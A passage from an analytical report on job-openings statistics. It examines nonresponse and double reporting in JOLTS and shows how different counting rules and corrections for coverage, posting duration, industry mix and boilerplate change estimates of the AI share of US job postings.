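| Openings rate (%) | 2013–14 | 2015–16 | 2017–18 | 2019–20 | 2021–22 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-site businesses | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
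| Multi-site businesses | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| Difference | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The rate rose by 2.3 percentage points at single-site businesses and by 2.0 points at multi-site businesses. Double reporting cannot explain the increase at single-site businesses, so the reply succeeds on this specific claim. Double reporting could still have occurred at multi-site businesses if real demand had grown much less there.

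The bureau's tests do not fully support its wider conclusion that the rise was mainly due to real economic changes. If cheaper online recruiting led employers of every kind to keep jobs open that they were in no hurry to fill, the openings rate would rise at both single-site and multi-site businesses, and neither test could detect this. Such jobs might meet the survey's definition of an opening, in which case the count would be correct but each opening would reflect less intention to hire than before.

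Nonresponse could also affect both kinds of business, and the researchers say it needs further study. Suppose 35 per cent of employers respond and have an openings rate of 6.4 per cent, while the rest have a rate of 5.4 per cent. The rate for all employers is 5.75 per cent, so the published figure is 0.65 points too high. If respondents and nonrespondents had the same openings rate in 2019–20, this error would account for about 30 per cent of the 2.2-point rise since then. It would account for the whole rise only if the rate among nonrespondents were about 3 per cent, less than half that of respondents.

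Postings offer some evidence independent of JOLTS, because employers' willingness to answer a survey has no effect on what a scraper collects. Postings on Indeed rebounded strongly after the first months of the pandemic, and Revelio's count of postings fell by roughly 30 per cent from January 2022, close to the fall in JOLTS. Nonresponse is therefore unlikely to have produced most of the rise in JOLTS openings. Postings cannot rule out an effect from cheaper recruiting, because it would have raised both counts.

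## What the adjustments do to estimates of AI-related demand

Stanford HAI reports that AI postings made up 2.56 per cent of US postings in 2025. Other counts for about the same time range from 0.8 to 4.2 per cent, partly because each organisation has its own rule for which postings to count. Gaps in coverage, differences in how long postings stay up and an unrepresentative mix of jobs can distort all of these figures.

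### What each rule admits

The AI Index figure comes from Lightcast, whose software searches the text of postings for terms on a list of AI skills. Lightcast's *How Can We Understand AI?* gives the rule as "Any job that requires one of those skills is an AI job," but the software does not establish whether the employer requires the skill. Our World in Data's description, that a posting counts if it "lists at least one AI-related skill", is more accurate. The list includes machine learning, robotics and AI ethics, but also ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, so a posting for an office manager who needs Copilot counts as much as one for an engineer who designs neural networks.

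The most general group of skills, called artificial intelligence, appears in 1.70 per cent of all US postings, or two thirds of AI postings. Machine learning appears in 0.99 per cent of all postings, generative AI in 0.41 per cent and AI agents in 0.23 per cent. The shares for the ten groups that Stanford HAI charts add up to 4.11 per cent, which is more than the overall share of AI postings because one posting can name skills from several groups.

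Indeed searches the postings on its own site for keywords such as "Machine Learning", "Data Science" and "Large Language Models", and 4.2 per cent of US postings contained at least one keyword at the end of December 2025 (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). The share rose to 4.9 per cent at the end of February 2026, 5.4 per cent at the end of April and 5.9 per cent in June, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's June 2026 update. Lightcast apparently does not treat data science as an AI skill, because the AI Index lists it among the other skills that employers request in AI postings.

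Much of the gap between 4.2 and 2.56 per cent is due to timing, since Indeed's figure is for the end of 2025 and Lightcast's is for the whole year. In June 2025, Indeed's share was still below its 2022 peak of 3.3 per cent, as Indeed's *Beyond the Headlines* shows. If it then rose steadily to 4.2 per cent, it averaged at most about 3.5 per cent over 2025.

The University of Maryland and LinkUp use a narrower rule and count only advertisements on employers' own websites. The University of Maryland's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026) puts AI postings at 1.13 per cent of the total in 2025 and describes them as demand for technical AI talent. The researchers trained a language model to identify these postings. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD-LinkUp AI Maps Transforms AI Job Tracking with Groundbreaking Approach* (2024), the model's results matched manual checks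 more than 90 per cent of the time, whereas keyword methods had produced up to 70 per cent false positives. If 70 per cent of Lightcast's AI postings were false positives, the remainder would be 0.77 per cent of all postings. But Maryland's rule treats jobs that only use AI tools as false positives, and Lightcast's rule is meant to include them.

The narrowest count comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) counted only jobs that contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems and found 331,445 such postings in 2025, about 0.8 per cent of the total. They included non-technical project managers on teams that build AI products, but excluded about half of all data scientists.

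The table shows how three of the rules would probably treat some hypothetical advertisements.

| Advertisement | Lightcast | Indeed | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who trains language models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marketing manager who must know ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | No |
| Analyst with "data science" as the only related term | No | Yes | No |
| Nurse, with a note that the hospital uses artificial intelligence to screen applicants | Possibly | Yes | No |

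CSET also used Lightcast's postings, so its count shows the effect of the rule alone. If all of CSET's postings also list an AI skill, only a third of Lightcast's AI postings are for jobs developing AI, and the rest are for jobs that use AI or whose advertisements only mention it. This is consistent with Lightcast's *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), which found that more than half of the 2024 postings asking for AI skills were outside information technology and computer science.

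CSET's count is itself uncertain. Experts labelled 1,023 postings by hand, and the researchers used these to write more than 60 automatic labelling rules. They applied the rules to 50,000 postings to train the classifier, then tested it on 108 others. The published accuracy figures imply that the classifier found 43 of 45 AI development postings and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 63.

Almost half of the test postings were for AI development, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the full dataset. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 0.2 per cent of the other postings in the full dataset, those errors would make up a quarter of the 331,445 it flagged. Checking a few thousand of those flagged postings would show how many were correct.

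### Multiplying every posting by the same factor

The AI Index does not give a national count of AI postings, but California's 170,881 were 17.18 per cent of the total, so the country had about 995,000. If those were 2.56 per cent of all postings, there were about 39 million postings in 2025. Interview Query's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index* supports this total with a separate figure of about 90,000 postings that mention AI agents, which is 0.23 per cent of 39 million.

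The simplest correction for missing jobs divides every count by the coverage ratio. With Burning Glass's figure of 85 per cent for 2016, the 995,000 AI postings become 1.17 million and the 39 million postings become about 46 million. The AI share is still 2.56 per cent, because the correction cancels:

(AI postings ÷ 0.85) ÷ (all postings ÷ 0.85) = AI postings ÷ all postings

Applying a single new-to-active ratio also leaves the AI share of postings unchanged, because dividing both the AI count and the total by 0.6 raises each by two thirds. A uniform correction is therefore no help to a researcher who is interested only in the share, and using one to estimate the number of AI jobs requires assuming that they are missing from the data as often as other jobs.

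### If the missing jobs are mostly not AI jobs

That assumption is almost certainly wrong, because the jobs that employers fill without an online advertisement are concentrated in work such as construction and food service. If c is the share of jobs that the dataset captures, a is the AI share among those jobs and u is the AI share among the missing ones, then

AI share of all jobs = c × a + (1 − c) × u

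Suppose the dataset captures 85 per cent of jobs and none of the missing 15 per cent are AI jobs. The AI share of all jobs is then 0.85 × 2.56, or 2.18 per cent. The number of AI jobs is still 995,000, so dividing it by 0.85 would overstate it by about 176,000.

The missing jobs probably include a few AI jobs. Corvi Careers' *AI job trends*, an analysis by a careers website, found AI terms in 0.41 per cent of postings for construction, trades, property and field work, 0.61 per cent in healthcare and life sciences, and 0.72 per cent in retail, food and hospitality. These figures cover advertised jobs, but they give a rough idea of how rare AI terms are in such work. A start-up that hires a machine-learning engineer through a friend would also raise u.

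The table applies the formula to several published coverage figures, with u at zero and at 0.6 per cent. It treats each figure as the share of jobs captured, although most are ratios of two counts. The 49 per cent figure is for 2020 and comes from Dalton, Kahn and Mueller, who compared postings with new openings.

| Share of jobs captured | AI count if divided by that share | AI share if no missing jobs are AI jobs | AI share if 0.6% of them are |
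|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.00 million | 2.53% | 2.54% |
| 85% | 1.17 million | 2.18% | 2.27% |
| 70% | 1.42 million | 1.79% | 1.97% |
| 49% | 2.03 million | 1.25% | 1.56% |

At the lowest coverage figure, the uniform correction doubles the number of AI jobs. If none of the missing jobs are AI jobs, the number stays at 995,000 and their share falls by half. If 0.6 per cent of the missing jobs are AI jobs, the number rises by about a quarter, to 1.24 million, and their share falls by about 40 per cent.

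### If AI postings stay open longer

The 2.56 per cent is a share of the postings that appeared during a year, whereas JOLTS counts the jobs open on one day. If AI postings stay up k times as long as others, their share of the postings live on a given day is

share of the stock = k × a ÷ (k × a + 1 − a)

With k at 1.5, this is 3.84 ÷ (3.84 + 97.44), or 3.8 per cent. This correction is larger than the one for missing jobs at 85 per cent coverage, and in the opposite direction.

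Nobody appears to have published how long AI postings stay up compared with others. MobiusEngine Jobs' *What job postings say about work* (2026), which tracks employers' own career sites, reports that 32 per cent of new US postings disappear within two weeks and half by day 28, but its figures cover all kinds of jobs. The closest substitute is Davis and colleagues' estimates of vacancy durations for 2001 to 2006. The average vacancy lasted 1.6 times as long in information as in the whole economy and about 1.45 times as long in finance, but hardly any longer in professional and business services. AI postings are common in all three, so a ratio of 1.5 is possible but probably somewhat high. A ratio of 1.2 would give 3.1 per cent.

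Under Lightcast's 60-day rule, reposting can make a five-month search for an AI specialist count as three postings in the annual total. The 2.56 per cent then already reflects some of the extra time that AI jobs take to fill, so multiplying it by the ratio of vacancy durations would count that time twice. The right value of k is the ratio of durations for individual postings. A Lightcast subscriber could calculate it from the start and end dates, though Lightcast makes errors in assigning end dates.

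How long postings stay up also affects the comparison with Indeed. Its tracker measures the postings on the site over seven days, so its AI share is close to a share of the stock of open postings. If AI postings stay up longer than others, Indeed's share would be higher than Lightcast's even if both companies used identical keywords.

### Using the JOLTS mix of industries

The AI Index gives AI shares by industry, so one can average them, weighting each industry by its share of JOLTS openings. The main obstacle is that the chart has no figures for construction, health care and social assistance, or accommodation and food services, which together had a third of all openings in July 2026. It also omits arts and entertainment and the "other services" category.

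The first three rows of the calculation below use JOLTS shares for July 2026. The shares for information and manufacturing are round-number assumptions, and the last row is the remainder. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), which uses Lightcast data, puts technology, media and telecoms at 3.1 per cent of US postings, so the assumed 2 per cent of openings for information is plausible.

| Industry | Share of openings | AI share, low | AI share, middle | AI share, high |
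|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction, health care, accommodation and food | 33.5% | 0% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Professional and business services | 15.7% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| Finance and insurance | 3.9% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Information | 2% | 13.2% | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Manufacturing | 6% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| All others | 38.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| **All industries** | **100%** | **1.5%** | **2.2%** | **3.0%** |

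For the industries missing from the chart, the low case assumes no AI postings, the middle case uses a figure close to those from Corvi Careers, and the high case uses the AI Index's figure for retail. Professional and business services combine professional, scientific and technical services, where 6.5 per cent of postings are AI postings, with administrative and waste services, where 0.5 per cent are. JOLTS does not publish openings for the two separately, so the estimate is a range, which assumes that between one third and two thirds of the openings are in the professional part. In the last row, most of the industries on the chart have shares between 1.3 and 2.4 per cent, and the lower figure of 1.0 allows for the two that the chart omits.

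The middle estimate of 2.2 per cent is about the same as the result of assuming that 15 per cent of jobs are missing and that none of them are AI jobs. This is partly because both corrections give more weight to builders and restaurants, so applying both would correct the same shortfall twice. The estimate is also sensitive to the information industry's assumed share of openings. Each percentage point moved to that industry from the last row raises the AI share by about 0.12 points.

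Industry weights do little about the excess of computer jobs among postings, which matters more for AI than for most subjects. The National Labor Exchange comparison found that computer jobs made up 7 per cent of postings and 4 per cent of job changes. Suppose the same is true of Lightcast's data and that 45 per cent of AI postings are for computer jobs. Weighting the postings to match job changes would then give each computer posting a weight of 0.57 and every other posting 1.03. The AI share becomes

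2.56 × (0.45 × 0.57 + 0.55 × 1.03) = 2.1 per cent

Hershbein and Kahn found a much larger excess in 2007, when computer jobs made up roughly 15 per cent of postings and 4 per cent of job starts. The same calculation with that excess gives 1.9 per cent. The reduction is limited because about half of Lightcast's AI postings are for jobs outside computing. An estimate restricted to AI developers would fall much further, since nearly all of them are in technical occupations.

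### Corrections compared with definitions

| Estimate | AI share |
|---|---|
| Lightcast's rule, as published for 2025 | 2.56% |
| The same, with all counts divided by 0.85 | 2.56% |
| The same, if the missing 15% of jobs include no AI jobs | 2.2% |
| The same, with the JOLTS mix of industries | 2.2% (1.5–3.0%) |
| The same, with computer jobs weighted to match job changes | 1.9–2.1% |
| The same, if AI postings stay open 1.5 times as long | 3.8% |
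| Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2025 | 0.8% |
| University of Maryland and LinkUp, 2025 | 1.13% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab, end of December 2025 | 4.2% |

The largest of the corrected figures, 3.8 per cent, is twice the smallest. Switching from Lightcast's rule to CSET's, with postings from the same company, cuts the share to a third. CSET's earlier method, which counted every posting in a set of AI-related occupations, makes an even larger difference. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita also applied it to all the postings from January 2010 to February 2026 and found 80 million AI postings, or 16.5 per cent of the total, compared with 1.6 million under the new rule.

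Definitions therefore usually affect the estimated share of AI jobs more than representativeness does, although this depends on how much of the job market is missing from the data. If the data capture only 49 per cent of jobs and the rest include no AI jobs, correcting for the missing jobs cuts the share by about half, which is almost as large an effect as the choice between Lightcast's rule and CSET's.

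CSET points out that official labour statistics do not neatly capture AI work, so they cannot show which rule is right. CSET's rule is better for studying the supply of people who can build AI systems. Lightcast's and Indeed's rules suit studies of how widely employers mention AI, provided that nobody describes the result as a number of AI specialists.

### Technical jobs advertised in many places

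A remote job that an employer advertises in every state can produce dozens of Lightcast postings. Software jobs are more likely than most to be remote, so these copies would raise AI's share of postings.

The AI Index's state figures show signs that employers advertise the same remote jobs in many states. AI postings make up 2.83 per cent of all postings in Wyoming but 2.38 per cent in Texas, and Delaware's share of 4.43 per cent is higher than California's 4.26 per cent. No state has fewer than 2,600 AI postings. Vermont and Wyoming may have more AI work than their size suggests, but remote jobs advertised in every state would produce the same pattern. They would add a similar number of postings to each state, which would affect the shares of small states most.

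If 2,600 of the AI postings in each state and the District of Columbia were copies of the same 2,600 remote jobs, they would account for about 133,000 postings, of which 130,000 would be duplicates. Removing the duplicates would lower the national count of AI postings by 13 per cent and the AI share to about 2.2 per cent. The effect could be smaller, since some of Wyoming's AI postings are for jobs in Wyoming. It could also be larger, because many employers advertise a job in ten cities without covering every state. A researcher with the data could measure the effect by looking for postings with the same employer, title and text in different places.

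### AI terms that say nothing about the job

A job posting can mention AI in a description of the employer, a statement about how the employer screens applicants or a warning to applicants about using chatbots. Suppose an employer has 10,000 postings, of which 300 are for people who work with AI, and adds a paragraph about its "AI-powered platform" to all of them. A simple keyword rule would count 10,000 AI postings, although the employer wants the same people as before.

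Such text is more common in some fields than in others. HR Dive, reporting on an Indeed analysis, wrote that AI was mainly part of the hiring process in service and healthcare roles, while its use and development were concentrated in technology, management and creative roles. More than 40 per cent of the AI mentions in human resources and in insurance postings involved AI-powered platforms and tools. Some of these jobs require people to use the tools, so some of the postings are relevant.

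Changes in the law can also add AI terms to advertisements. Wilson (2026), in *Ontario*, reported in July that the share of postings mentioning AI had tripled in the Canadian province. Since January 2026, Ontario's Working for Workers Four Act has required employers with at least 25 workers to state in public advertisements whether they use AI to screen or select applicants. Part of the increase may therefore come from employers complying with the law. Comparing Ontario with other provinces, or excluding these statements from the count, would show how much.

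Lightcast's skill model considers the surrounding words and may ignore some boilerplate, but nobody has published how much. Boilerplate affects CSET's classifier less, because experts based the classifier's training labels mainly on each job's title, duties and responsibilities. If boilerplate becomes more common each year, it will raise the estimated growth rate of AI-related demand as well as its level, and none of the corrections for coverage or job mix will remove this effect.

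### Revised history

The 2025 edition of the AI Index put AI postings at 1.8 per cent of US postings in 2024, a figure Lightcast has since revised. The 2026 edition put the share for 2025 at 2.56 per cent. Interview Query reports that this was 55 per cent higher than a year earlier, which implies a revised 2024 share of about 1.65 per cent. Comparing the 2025 share with the old 1.8 per cent would give growth of 42 per cent instead of 55.

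Stanford HAI warns in a footnote that historical counts may differ from earlier editions and refers readers to a Lightcast notice. The notice's table of changed volumes does not list the United States. In January 2026, Lightcast made a separate change that raised US national counts by about 5 per cent from January 2023 onward. If none of the added postings were AI postings, the AI share for 2024 would fall from 1.8 per cent to about 1.7 per cent, which could explain roughly half of the revision. Changes to the skill list or to the software that identifies skills may account for the rest.

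Lightcast updates its list of AI skills every year and applies the new list to older postings too. New terms still raise recent figures more than earlier ones, because employers were not advertising for "agentic AI" in 2015. The effect on the latest growth rate is modest. Postings that mention AI agents rose from about 0.06 per cent of all postings in 2024 to 0.23 per cent in 2025. Even if none of them had listed any other AI skill, excluding them would reduce growth in the AI share only from 55 per cent to about 47 per cent.

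Figures from studies that use different versions of the data should not be joined into one series. *By Degrees* (Galeano, Hodge and Ruder, 2025), for example, examined demand for AI skills in Lightcast postings from 2010 to 2024, before these revisions were made. The safe way to measure growth from 2024 to 2025 is to take both years' figures from the 2026 edition.

The University of Maryland's series has a different inconsistency. Its 2026 release puts AI postings at 0.28 per cent of the total in 2022 and 1.13 per cent in 2025, a fourfold rise. But LinkUp's *AI Jobs* (2026), a summary of the same study, gives 34,272 AI postings out of 6,988,023 in the first quarter of 2022, or 0.49 per cent. For the last quarter of that year, the University of Maryland's *ChatGPT Fueling AI Job Surge Amid Overall Employment Slowdown* (2025) gives 29,509 AI postings. Total postings were no higher that quarter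 than in the first, so the AI share was at least 0.42 per cent. An average of 0.28 per cent for the year would require about 0.1 per cent in each of the two middle quarters, which is hard to believe. If the 2022 share was about 0.45 per cent, the 2025 share was two and a half times as high.

### AI postings and AI hiring

If the growth in AI postings reflects demand for people with AI skills, hiring of those people should grow too. The AI Index reports LinkedIn's measure of this hiring, which draws on the jobs and skills that members list. By this measure, the AI hiring rate in the United States grew by 9 per cent relative to the overall hiring rate in 2025, while the AI share of postings grew by 55 per cent.

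Part of the difference comes from using a rate. A hiring rate compares hires with the size of the group, so if the group grows, hires can rise faster than the rate. Stanford HAI reports that the share of LinkedIn members with AI talent rose by at least 75 per cent, or an average of about 10 per cent a year, in every country in its sample between 2019 and 2025. If the US share rose by 10 per cent in 2025, AI hires grew by about 20 per cent relative to all hires (1.09 × 1.10). That is still much less than the growth in postings.

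Employers may be struggling to fill the jobs, in which case the postings reflect real demand that hiring has not yet met. They may also be adding AI terms, such as "ChatGPT", to advertisements for marketing and other jobs they would have filled anyway, and the people they hire might not count as AI talent on LinkedIn. The second explanation probably matters more, because so many of Lightcast's AI postings are for non-technical jobs, but neither source can separate the two.

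CSET's estimate of 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026, about 0.3 per cent of employment, is itself based on postings, so it is not an independent check on them. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita took the share of postings in each occupation that were for AI development and multiplied it by the number of people employed in that occupation. This assumes that AI development makes up a similar share of postings and existing jobs, which they acknowledge nobody has directly tested for AI roles. In a growing field, AI work should make up a larger share of advertised jobs than of existing ones, so the estimate may be too high.

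CSET's figures imply 0.64 postings per AI development worker in 2025, compared with about 0.24 per filled job in the whole economy. If each posting had led to one hire, employers would have hired the equivalent of almost two thirds of the AI development workforce that year. Fast growth and frequent job changes could explain some of the high ratio, but repeated and unfilled postings probably contribute too.

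### Growth, rankings and numbers of jobs

All four sources show a rise in AI postings since 2023, although they use different rules and different collections of postings. A constant bias could not have caused this rise. If demand had not changed, the relative coverage or duration of AI postings would have had to rise by more than half within a year to produce Lightcast's 55 per cent growth. That is implausible, although a rapid spread of boilerplate could explain part of the increase.

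The sources agree less about earlier years. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita found that AI development postings fell in both number and share in 2023, and Indeed Hiring Lab found a decline from early 2022 until mid-2023. The University of Maryland, however, reported that AI postings grew in 2023.

The AI share of postings can also rise while the number of AI postings falls. Total postings on Indeed fell from about 160 per cent of their pre-pandemic level in early 2022 to 106 per cent at the end of 2025, while the AI share rose from its earlier peak of 3.3 per cent to a record 4.2 per cent. The number of AI postings was therefore about 16 per cent lower than in early 2022 (106 × 4.2 against 160 × 3.3). By June 2026 the number was roughly 13 per cent above its earlier peak. In technology, postings mentioning AI were about 45 per cent above their February 2020 level at the end of 2025, but total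 postings were 34 per cent below theirs.

The top of the industry ranking is fairly secure. Information had an AI share of 13.2 per cent in 2025, twice that of professional, scientific and technical services. For information to fall below professional services, more than half of its jobs would have to be missing from the data, none of the missing jobs could be AI jobs, and the professional services data would have to be complete. Weighting by industry cannot change the ranking, because it doesn't depend on how many postings each industry has. PwC also puts technology, media and telecoms first, but it uses the same Lightcast data with the industries grouped differently.

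Indeed's own postings provide better support, although they are grouped by occupation. In December 2025, AI terms appeared in 45 per cent of postings in data and analytics, at least 20 per cent in software development, 15 per cent in marketing, 9 per cent in human resources and 6 per cent in accounting.

Industries with similar shares are harder to rank. Finance and insurance had 5.3 per cent and manufacturing 4.7 per cent, but manufacturing was slightly ahead in 2024. If the finance data were missing 13 per cent of jobs, none of them AI jobs, and the manufacturing data were complete, manufacturing would be ahead again. Studies of a single industry avoid this comparison. *AI on the Factory Floor* (Tito 2026), for example, draws its evidence from manufacturing postings.

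The claim about the number of AI jobs is the least reliable. The 995,000 AI postings in 2025 are a full-year total and include jobs that employers advertised more than once or in several states. JOLTS openings averaged about 7.1 million in 2025, and applying Lightcast's AI share to them gives about 182,000 AI jobs open on a typical day. The figure is about 155,000 with the correction for missing jobs and about 270,000 with the correction for duration. CSET's rule gives about 57,000.
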